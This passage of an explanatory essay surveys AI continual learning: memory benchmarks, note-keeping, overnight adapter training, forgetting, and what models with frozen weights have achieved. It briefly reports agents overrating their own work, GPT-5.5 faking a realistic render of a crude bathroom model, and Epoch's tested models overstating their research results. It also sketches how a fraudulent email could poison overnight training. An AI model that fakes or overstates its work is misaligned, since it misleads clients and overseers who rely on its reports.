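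The researchers tested several memory designs. "Full context" keeps the whole history in the context window, and "notepad" has the model update a set of notes at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex summarise the history when it gets long. The table gives averages over the six series. Scores are relative to GPT-5.4 working without memory, so a negative score means the system did worse than that baseline.

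| Memory design | Model | Gain (%) | Score (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
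| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | −0.2 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | −5.6 | 15.2 |

All twelve systems learned something on average, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for Sonnet 4.6, and ACE did badly despite costing the most. The evidence is weaker for the other models, since Mem0 matched full context's gain with GPT-5.4 and the notepad slightly exceeded it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of these differences are also within the margin of error.

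The task series are also short, which favours full context, because memory systems exist mainly for histories that don't fit in the context window. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa leaves open whether full context would still work well over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

The models in the table were also no longer the newest by late 2026. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, still listed only these twelve systems on its public leaderboard in late November. In Martin's experiment, which used the database series, Fable 5 kept much better notes than Sonnet 4.6, so the table probably understates what the latest models can do.

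### Outdated beliefs and other failures

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents cling to wrong early beliefs, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. This can happen because the change to the database adds a column of updated prices for electronics but leaves the old column in place. A query that follows an old note still runs and returns a number, so only a wrong answer prompts the agent to check the note. According to Asawa, the agents were even told that the database had changed.

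In his talk, he offered the possible explanation that a model may treat information with more confidence after writing it down, and that revising a note may be harder for it than writing one. He called this an intuition he had not yet tested.

Agents could also revise their predictions too quickly. In the sales series, one agent decided that its sales forecasts for a king-size bed frame in New York were too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its next feedback suggested that this was too low, it switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. It gave the latest result too much weight relative to what it had seen over several years.

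Sometimes the agent didn't use the right information even though it was in the record. In the medical series, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from successive studies that each measured different things. At the fifteenth study, it treated 28 of the groups as part of a different dataset and gave them all the same estimates, although earlier studies had included the measurements it needed.

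A memory design that helps with one task can be worse than no memory on another. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard stake in poker) over 120 hands, but it won 317 when the researchers wiped its memory after every hand. The same model and notepad had the largest gain of any system at forecasting furniture sales.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) arranged some series of coding, research and language tasks so that solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks would be useful later, and left this to chance in others. The arranged series distinguished much more clearly between memory designs that helped agents learn and ones that didn't. In the unarranged series and on held-out test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

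To find out why, Shu and colleagues built a memory that stores records of past work, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before consolidation. They conclude that agents need better ways to reuse past learning without being misled by it. Someone starting a new job faces the same problem, since some habits from the last job will help and others will be wrong.

### A month in an office

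Suppose an assistant starts work at a small architecture firm with a notes file and a search tool, but no written guide to how the office works. It sends a £7,000 invoice to the director, who replies that Priya should see it first. The assistant writes in its notes that invoices go to Priya. When it later sends her a £200 bill for printer paper, she explains that she only checks invoices above £5,000. The assistant corrects the note and handles invoices properly from then on, and a new colleague who read the file could do the same.

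In the third week, Priya goes on holiday and asks the assistant to send large invoices to Tom. It updates the note. When she comes back, nobody tells the assistant, because everyone else can see her at her desk, so it keeps sending large invoices to Tom. An end date in the note would have prevented this, but Priya didn't give one and the assistant didn't ask.

Some habits never get into the notes because nobody mentions them. When the director answers "fine" to a drawing, he usually has doubts, and people who have worked there for a while know to go and talk to him. The assistant could work this out by comparing a month of his replies with the changes he later asked for, but only if something prompted it to. A background process like dreaming might find the pattern if it had access to both the replies and the revised drawings.

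After a month, a good human assistant would also read the office's email differently. If a client who normally writes long, friendly messages sent two curt lines, she would notice at once that something was wrong. The AI assistant uses the same weights on day 30 as on day 1. It can notice the change if its notes on the client are in the context window, but the curt message may contain nothing that would prompt a search program to retrieve them.

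Simulations suggest that memory helps with much ordinary work. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models on 30 simulated workdays with various agent programs and memory systems. For every model, each memory system scored higher than the same agent program without memory, but no system was best for all models. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

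The software surrounding the model sometimes had a large effect on scores. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent program called Hermes scored 59.8% and Claude Code scored 46.0%, each using only its built-in memory. *SCLATE* attributes the difference to Hermes's tools for managing skills and to a rule that made the agent verify its work. With most other models, the gap was smaller or Claude Code did better. Good software may therefore make up for some of what a weaker model fails to record or check.

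### Whether notes are enough

People also rely on external memory. Doctors consult patients' files and accountants look up last year's returns, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. The young people with developmental amnesia could not keep track of their appointments unaided, and a diary is the obvious remedy. If a person with a notebook counts as a capable worker, it seems unfair to exclude the notebook when judging a machine. Hou and colleagues make a similar argument.

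Text also has practical advantages over weights. The architects can open the assistant's file, see that invoices still go to Tom and fix the mistake in a few seconds. They can also copy the file to a second assistant or go back to last week's version. Finding and correcting the weights that hold a single fact is harder.

The comparison with human notebooks is incomplete because the doctor's brain has also changed. Years of practice taught her to recognise a worrying rash before she opens the file, and to know which part of the file to open. Her notebook records some of what she learned, but reading it would not give a first-year student the same skill. A model with frozen weights depends on its notes for everything it has learned since its release, and it has to find each note before it can use it.

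Notes can affect how a model perceives things. An assistant that has just read that a client is usually chatty may well notice when that client sends a curt email. But the effect lasts only while the note is in the context window, and it is limited to things the model can put into words and has a cue to look up.

Asawa expects researchers to get a lot more out of notes and context over the next year or two. In the long run, he thinks real continual learning will require models that change their weights, and he would train them from the start to be good at learning. He compares today's approach to a three-year-old who knows everything but can't learn anything new. His benchmark does not yet include results for any system that updates its weights, so it can't show whether such systems are needed.

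Much of the disagreement is about positive transfer. Suppose an assistant keeps notes at five architecture firms and then starts at a sixth. If it picks up the sixth firm's habits much faster than it did the first's, it has learned something from its notes about how offices work, such as the need to ask who approves invoices and when a temporary arrangement ends. If it makes the same mistakes in its first month as it did at the first firm, it has stored facts about five firms without getting better at learning.

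## Moving experience into the weights

An assistant that learned an office's habits through training wouldn't have to look them up each time. The brain does something similar when the hippocampus replays events to the neocortex. Researchers have built several artificial versions of this process and tested most of them on models with one to eight billion weights. The results are mixed, and getting a model to learn from its own experience has proved harder than giving it notes to consult.

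### Why reading something once isn't enough

Suppose a woman tells an assistant, "My sister Ana, who is coming on Tuesday, can't eat peanuts", and a program trains the model on that sentence overnight. The model becomes more likely to finish that sentence with "peanuts". The next day the woman asks whether satay would be all right for dinner. The training included no examples that connect that question to Ana's allergy.

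*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that isolated this problem. Models trained on a fact in only one wording memorised it but failed simple questions that phrased it differently, while models trained on many paraphrases could answer reliably.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. A model had to answer the questions without being shown the passage. It got 31.9% right before training on it, 33.4% after training on the passage alone, and 48.1% with the full method, which also trains the model on texts it generates from the passage. When the model trained on 200 passages in one run, it scored 32.0% without the generated texts and 44.3% with the full method.

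The researchers call the generated texts "dreams". The model writes several for each passage, and a program trains a separate copy of the model on each one. The model receives a reward when a text improves a copy's answers, so it gradually learns to write better study material. Without this step, their best system's score fell from 48.9% to 35.7%.

For Ana, the generated texts might include a short conversation in which someone suggests satay and the assistant points out that the sauce contains peanuts. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that Gemini used new facts more flexibly after training on written-out inferences.

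### Training an adapter overnight

Many of these methods train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here W is a table of the model's original weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A produces a change for every weight in W, but the program trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W contains. However, it can make only a limited range of changes.

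Training leaves W unchanged, so a developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back, or keep a different adapter for each user. But the model can still forget while the adapter is attached, because the adapter also affects its answers about everything else.

Dennis and colleagues compared nightly adapter training with the repeated summaries that coding assistants write when their context windows fill up. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten conversations between a programmer and an assistant, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, about projects such as a game and a security scanner. Claude also extracted 1,146 test questions, most about facts such as where the project stored its data, and the rest about the programmer's preferences or corrections to the assistant's mistakes. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

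For the summary method, a program cut each conversation to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. After three rounds, the model had the latest summary and the latest work in its context window and answered questions about the original conversation.

For the training method, Claude listed the facts in the original conversation and its three continuations, then wrote 20 short exchanges between a user and an assistant about each fact, or about 18,000 exchanges per project. A program trained an adapter on the full set eight times over. The model then answered the questions with nothing about the project in its context window. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

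| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Summary after three rounds | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained adapter | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Full original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The trained model answered more than twice as many questions as the model with summaries. Most of the damage from summarising came in the first round, when the score fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. Summaries kept general preferences fairly well but often dropped specific details, such as a configuration value or the fix for a particular bug.

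Developers often stop training when the average loss on held-out examples starts to rise, but doing so here would have hidden some of the benefit. In this experiment the loss rose after the third pass through the data, while the model's answers kept improving until the eighth. The rise came from a small number of words to which the model gave almost no probability. These words did little harm to the score because the judge, another copy of Claude, accepted answers that were worded differently. The median loss per word tracked accuracy almost perfectly.

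The experiment left out an obvious comparison, a program that searches the full transcripts. The adapter was trained on those transcripts, while the model with summaries no longer had access to them. Dennis and colleagues also chose eight passes by checking performance on the test questions, which may have raised the adapter's score slightly.

The method also avoids the hardest part of continual learning, which is keeping old knowledge without retraining on it. In each round, the program trains a new adapter from scratch on the facts from every conversation so far. Scores stayed between 80% and 82% over the three rounds, but the old facts were always in the training data, which grows with each conversation. Training on four conversations took about an hour and a half on a data-centre chip. If a programmer had one such conversation a day and training time grew in proportion, training would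 take more than 37 hours after 100 days, which is too long to run overnight.

### Learning without going back

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, in which a model can't train on old material again. Its system, SCoL, gave 100 SQuAD passages to Qwen2.5-7B one at a time and updated the model's weights after each. For every passage, the model listed up to ten of its 28 layers to change. A program attached adapters to those layers, trained them on statements that followed from the passage, and merged them into the model.

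The model learned which layers to choose by trial and error on other passages. It proposed ten lists for each passage, and the program tried them all and gave each a reward:

$$r = a_{\text{new}} - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(b_s - a_s\right)$$

Here a_new is the model's accuracy on passage t, the one it has just learned. For each earlier passage s, b_s is the model's accuracy on s just after learning it, and a_s is its accuracy on s now. λ sets how much forgetting reduces the reward. Suppose the model scores 40% on the new passage and has lost 10, 0 and 20 percentage points on three earlier ones. The average loss is 10 points, so with λ = 1 the reward is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

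The next table shows the model's accuracy on each passage right after it learned that passage, and its average accuracy on earlier passages after it had gone through all 100.

| Method | Straight after (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| One adapter trained on all passages together | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| One passage at a time, without choosing layers | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL with no penalty for forgetting | 34.3 | 14.6 |
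| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

SCoL forgot far less than ordinary training on one passage at a time, which left the model almost unable to answer questions. But at the end, the SCoL model still answered fewer questions correctly than the original model, which had read none of the passages. The learned choice of layers also did little to prevent forgetting. When the last ten layers were always the ones changed, the model scored only 28.8% straight after each passage, but it still scored 20.1% at the end.

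SCoL did better on long texts. The researchers divided each text into pieces of 2,048 tokens, updated the model after each piece and then asked it a question without showing it the text. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole text in its context window. On texts up to twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%. The test used only 40 shorter texts and 20 longer ones, so differences this small may be due to chance.

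Another way to limit forgetting is to change far fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) replaces some of a model's ordinary layers with memory layers, each containing a very large table of slots. For each token, the model looks up a few slots by a process like attention, using at most about 0.03% of the table's weights. The slots are part of the model, so gradient descent can train them like any other weights.

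To learn a new text, a program compares how often the text uses each slot with how often the original training data used it. Suppose the text uses one slot 40 times and another 15 times, but nearly all other texts also use the first slot and hardly any use the second. The program would update the second slot, because changing it is less likely to disturb what the model has already learned. The dentate gyrus's sparse codes reduce interference in a similar way.

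*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models. On two sets of trivia questions, the models learned quickly and forgot very little. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, they learned less and became far worse at school mathematics problems. These tests cover facts, which are well suited to storage in separate memory slots. A skill such as judging whether a client is annoyed depends on what many experiences have in common, and storing each experience in its own slots wouldn't capture that.

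### Behaving as if the text were there

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a text as it would answer with the text in view. One form of the loss uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\right)$$

The first set comes from a "teacher" that has both the text c and a question q in its context window, and the second from a "student" that has only the question. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. Suppose the question is whether Ana can eat satay. The teacher, which has the message about her allergy in its context, gives "no" a probability of 95%, and the student gives it 40%. The loss is then about 0.70, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Training on many such questions teaches the student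 to use the fact, whereas training on the message itself mostly teaches it the wording.

Distillation normally requires gradient descent on every new text. CLAM, the system in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, avoids this with a second network that has learned in advance to write adapters. After each session, the second network reads the activity that the conversation produced in the language model and updates a fixed-size table of numbers. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

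$$Q_t = (1 - g_t)\,Q_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

Here Q is the table, x is what the network extracted from the new session, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each row changes. If g is close to 0, the row hardly changes. If g is 0.1 for a row in each of ten sessions, about 35% of the row's original contents remain. The second network then turns the table into an adapter that is about 7 megabytes however many sessions there have been.

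CLAM also keeps the conversations as text and retrieves the five passages closest to each question. Its developers tested it with three open models on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, two sets of questions about long conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Adapter only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | LoCoMo | 21.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | LongMemEval-S | 15.6 | 35.3 | 39.3 |
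| Qwen3 4B | LoCoMo | 22.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | LongMemEval-S | 15.0 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Mistral 7B | LoCoMo | 23.8 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | LongMemEval-S | 15.6 | 46.8 | 53.2 |

The adapter alone supplied much less information than a simple search, but the two worked best together. On LoCoMo, the adapter added 12 to 15 percentage points on questions where the search had missed the relevant passage. When the researchers supplied the right passages, it still added about five points for the two smaller models but nothing for Mistral. The gains on LongMemEval-S were smaller and may be due to chance.

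It is less clear that the adapter accumulates knowledge over many sessions. When the researchers erased the table after every session, the adapter's score on LoCoMo fell by about five points for the two smaller models but rose from 23.8% to 24.1% for Mistral, the largest.

### Learning at several speeds

CLS theory describes one fast learner and one slow one. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose a whole range of speeds. They point out that a transformer has only the two extremes. The keys and values it uses for attention change with every token, while the rest of its weights never change after training. Their design adds blocks of weights that change at different intervals. If a block's interval is C tokens, its weights after token t are

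$$\theta_{t} = \begin{cases}\theta_{t-1} - \eta\sum_{i=t-C+1}^{t}\nabla L_i & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } C\\[4pt] \theta_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ∇Lᵢ is the list of slopes for token i. In a text of 8,192 tokens, a block with an interval of 512 would change 16 times and one with an interval of 2,048 would change four times. The fast block adapts sooner but also loses things sooner. If a slower block still holds some of what the fast one has lost, the fast block can partly recover it.

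The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle. They trained versions with up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch and converted existing Llama models with about three and eight billion. In one test, the converted models had to translate from Kalamang and Manchu, two languages absent from their pretraining data, after learning them in sequence from material in context. An ordinary model lost most of what it had gained. A version of Hope with three extra speeds translated almost as well as an ordinary model that learned each language separately.

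Hope was much worse at finding exact details when its fast-changing weights replaced attention. In one search through 16,000 tokens, a version without attention, trained from scratch, found the right item 14.8% of the time, while an ordinary transformer found it 61.4% of the time. A version that kept attention and added the blocks that update at different speeds scored 60.8%. This supports the view that a system needs a store for exact details as well as weights that learn gradually, although here the store was ordinary attention.

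In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Google's announcement of the work, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) described it as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep*, which they wrote with two other researchers the following year, describes Hope as only postponing forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same weights as the old.

The 2026 paper therefore adds a "sleep" phase. From time to time, the system switches on some unused weights in a slower block and trains them by self-distillation to take over what a faster block has learned, leaving the slower block's older weights unchanged. This resembles giving each task its own module and has the same drawback: the slower parts of the model need more capacity as they learn. In the language test, the new version again kept nearly all of its ability in both languages, while ordinary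 fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one.

### What companies do now

In May 2026, Dennis and colleagues wrote that assistants in production "overwhelmingly leave user weights frozen" and rely on text for memory. But some companies often retrain their models on what users do. In September 2025, for example, the makers of the code editor Cursor described training its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted, and releasing new versions several times a day. This continually trains one model that all users share. Such a model can learn that programmers dislike long suggestions. But if one programmer wants underscores in function names and another wants capital letters, it can't adopt both as its default.

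Retraining a shared model also leaves the developer in control, whereas a model that learned for one person as it worked would change without anyone at the company checking each change. Shared retraining is already practical for a narrow task where users constantly show whether a suggestion was good, but that doesn't mean learning for each person is close to practical.

### Why most assistants still have fixed weights

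Cost is one obstacle to personal adapters. Dennis and colleagues estimate that their method, run on rented computers, costs about $5 per user per night for a model with seven billion weights. That is $150 a month, several times the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription, and larger models would cost more to train. But storing adapters is cheap, since a million of CLAM's would take up about seven terabytes. CLAM also needs only about ten seconds to process a long conversation. Cost is therefore a good reason not to retrain a model for every user each night, but a weaker reason to avoid personal weights altogether.

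A bigger practical problem is that an adapter works only with the model it was made for. Developers replace their models often, and each time they would have to rebuild every user's adapter, whereas a text file about Ana's allergy works with the new model immediately. CLAM's second network also needs retraining for each new language model. The right settings can change too. In *EVAF*, Han (2026) tried to consolidate only the surprising and emotionally charged parts of a conversation, and found that settings tuned on a model with 124 million weights caused catastrophic forgetting in larger ones.

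Privacy is the strongest reason not to train a shared model on personal facts, since the model might reveal Ana's allergy to a stranger. Personal adapters largely avoid this risk, and Dennis and colleagues count privacy as an advantage because people could train them on their own computers. In their experiment, training took about eight hours on a high-end home graphics card. But this works only for downloadable models small enough to run at home, which rules out many of the best ones.

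Any system that learns from conversations can learn false things from them. In one of Dennis and colleagues' own examples, their program extracted the false lesson that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new, then generated 20 practice conversations from it. The test counted the model as correct if it repeated a claim made in the conversation, so learning this mistake would have raised its score.

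A fraudster could exploit this by sending an office an email claiming that invoices from a certain supplier no longer need approval. If the assistant trained on the email overnight, nobody could find and delete the false rule as they could in a notes file. Removing it would mean retraining the adapter without the email. In a shared model, the same attack could affect every user.

Safety testing is another obstacle. Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety tests, such as checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, but the results apply only to the version tested. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether nightly training weakened these refusals, and they recommend auditing every adapter before use. If each audit took ten minutes of computing, auditing a million adapters would take about 167,000 hours of computing every night. A model like Hope changes while it reads, so there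 would be no time to audit each new version before it was used.

These obstacles would matter less if personal weights made assistants much more useful, but so far the benefit looks small. Adding CLAM's adapter to a simple search raised scores by 2 to 11 percentage points, and developers would have to test, rebuild and correct the adapters. Saved text is cheaper, easier to fix and good enough for many users. That is probably the main reason companies have kept using it, although the need for safety testing might alone stop a cautious developer even if adapters worked better.

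Researchers have already built the brain-like parts, so a missing part is a poor explanation. Dennis and colleagues' system has a record of events, a form of replay and a learner that trains on the replayed material, and a company could copy it today. The difficulty is making the parts work over a long time, which the brain somehow does without replaying its whole past every night. That system remembers well by training on everything again, while SCoL, which can't go back to old passages, ends up worse than a model that never learned them. The two experiments used different tests, but the contrast fits CLS theory's claim that a slow learner needs to keep practising old material.

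It may also be a mistake to judge consolidation by how many facts it preserves. In an ICML position paper, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose keeping particular facts and events in a separate long-term memory and updating the main model only occasionally, with general lessons that improve its abilities. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that the brain should consolidate only what improves its predictions. A fair test of the proposal would measure whether such updates help an assistant learn the habits of a new office faster, but most experiments so far have asked models to recall what they were told.

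## What AI has achieved without continual learning

Nearly all AI systems in use have fixed weights, so their record tests the argument's first premise, that a generally intelligent system must be able to learn continually. If the premise is right, these systems should keep failing at some kinds of work however well their developers train them. Park, Rolls and Hassabis, whom Kantrowitz interviewed in January 2026, all accept at least part of the argument, and each named things AI could not do.

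| Claim | Date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls: generative AI was notorious for failing at logical and spatial reasoning | 2024 | Models reason far better but still make mistakes in 3D design |
| Park: statistical learning alone could hardly solve abstract logical problems | 2026 | AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Park: models could not keep a 1,000-page book or a year-long project coherent | 2026 | Agents finish some projects that take people days, which is still far short of a year |
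| Hassabis: AI was "nowhere near" inventing something like general relativity | January 2026 | AI had solved open problems in physics, but not invented a theory of that kind |
| Hassabis: nobody knew how to make a model change as it learned from its users | January 2026 | Most assistants still relied on saved text |

### Famous problems in mathematics

The claims about reasoning have held up worst. Park argued that although the principle of multiplication is simple, a system can't learn it by getting used to examples, because there are infinitely many multiplication problems. Park wrote that solving high-level logical problems this way, without semantic memory, "would be nearly impossible". Park accepted that models did well on many standard tests, but thought they needed extensive training on similar problems and struggled with unfamiliar ones.

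In 2026, AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Nobody had proved it before, so a model could not have learned the proof from examples.

AI has also solved nearly all the problems in a very difficult mathematics test. FrontierMath is a set of problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its top level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

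Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

Park's paper already contains a possible reply, that large-scale training and the ease of checking proofs make up for the missing memory. Park could add that engineers now surround models with other software. If a team of agents keeps its partial results and failed attempts in shared files, those files partly serve as an explicit memory.

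Both points are fair, but anyone who makes them has to give up the original prediction. If a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis with enough training, a proof checker and some files, then abstract reasoning doesn't require a memory system like the hippocampus. The remaining case for such a system has to come from open-ended work, where answers are hard to check. Park does say that models will struggle there.

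Hassabis told Kantrowitz that proving a conjecture is much easier than coming up with an important new one, and that it doesn't matter how many existing problems AI solves. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't meet his standard, because Bernhard Riemann came up with the hypothesis.

However, that standard has little to do with continual learning. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes the test Hassabis has proposed. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model with fixed weights could pass if it had good enough ideas and somewhere to store its calculations.

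### Freelance projects

Paid work is often less completely specified than a mathematical problem. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of it AI can do, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelancing website Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

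An AI agent gets the client's brief and any files that came with it. In one project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only file is a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the agent passes.

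In October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose to 15.8% in less than eight months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

| Model | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
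| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The increase came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the three models it tested in 2026 (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent as a critic, because the first tended to overrate its own work and rarely examined it closely. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision.

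This gives some support to Park's view that models lack metacognition, the ability to judge what they do and don't know. It also suggests a way around the problem, since a second copy of the same kind of model can do some of the judging.

The index also tests Park's claim that models lose their advantage when answers are hard to check. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an automated judge. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge missed faults that showed up only when someone opened the files in the right program. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of it. Checking this work properly is slow and requires people, yet the best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

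### Why the other projects fail

Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, but this probably has little to do with continual learning. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job. They left out projects that required talking to a client and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent therefore has no chance to learn a client's tastes over several months, and a perfect score wouldn't show that it could do so.

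The known reasons for failure also suggest problems other than a lack of continual learning. Scale AI, which helped create the index, found that early agents could often create an image, a sound recording or a program from scratch at a professional level, but failed when a job involved complicated editing, unfamiliar tools or a precise series of instructions. The Center for AI Safety later said agents were still weakest at using graphical programs. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude.

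The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that take people longer. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled professional would transcribe quickly. If they failed mainly because they lost track of long projects, they should have done worse on the longer ones. Memory problems therefore don't seem to be the main obstacle, though this doesn't rule them out, because human working time is only a rough guide to how much an agent has to remember.

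Continual learning might still have helped indirectly. The freelancers who supplied the projects had averaged 2,341 hours and 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. That experience is partly why they know how to make a ring that a jeweller would accept. An agent that improved with every commission might acquire the same skill.

But the models got better at this work because developers trained new ones, without any learning from individual clients. The index is therefore good evidence that broad training can replace much of the general experience a freelancer accumulates. It can't show whether training can replace the familiarity that comes from working with one client for years.

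### Inventing a training method

Research depends more on learning during the job, because each experiment should affect the next. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently devised. Neither model had seen the human method. Each ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement each model achieved.

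GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports also overstated their results.

A lack of continual learning could partly explain this. A researcher who has trained models for ten years remembers many ideas that sounded good and failed, including some that nobody published. A language model is trained on written accounts of other people's experiments but has no comparable history of its own.

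But this was a single project, and an agent can keep its results in its context window or in files. An agent that overstates its results is misjudging evidence it already has, and better long-term memory wouldn't necessarily correct that. Epoch also tested two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so the missing knowledge was only part of the difficulty.

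To isolate the effect of continual learning, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same series of related research problems, letting the first keep everything it learned and making the second start each problem afresh. If the first copy did much better than the second by the tenth problem, experience would be an important part of what the models in Epoch's test lacked.

### Learning from feedback at work

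In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that human workers are valuable mainly because they improve with feedback, and less because of raw intelligence. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who reads the instructions and tries to play without ever having practised. Even if the instructions improve, no student can adjust her breathing after hearing the sound she makes.

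*How to Get to AGI*, a set of notes, makes the same case. It accepts that models may start out very capable, but argues that users can't improve them through high-level feedback and are stuck with the abilities the models came with. It also repeats AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of a language model to a co-worker with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories, which H.M. had after his operation.

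Patel later pointed out that companies were paying for practice environments in which models could learn particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be little point in teaching them each skill beforehand.

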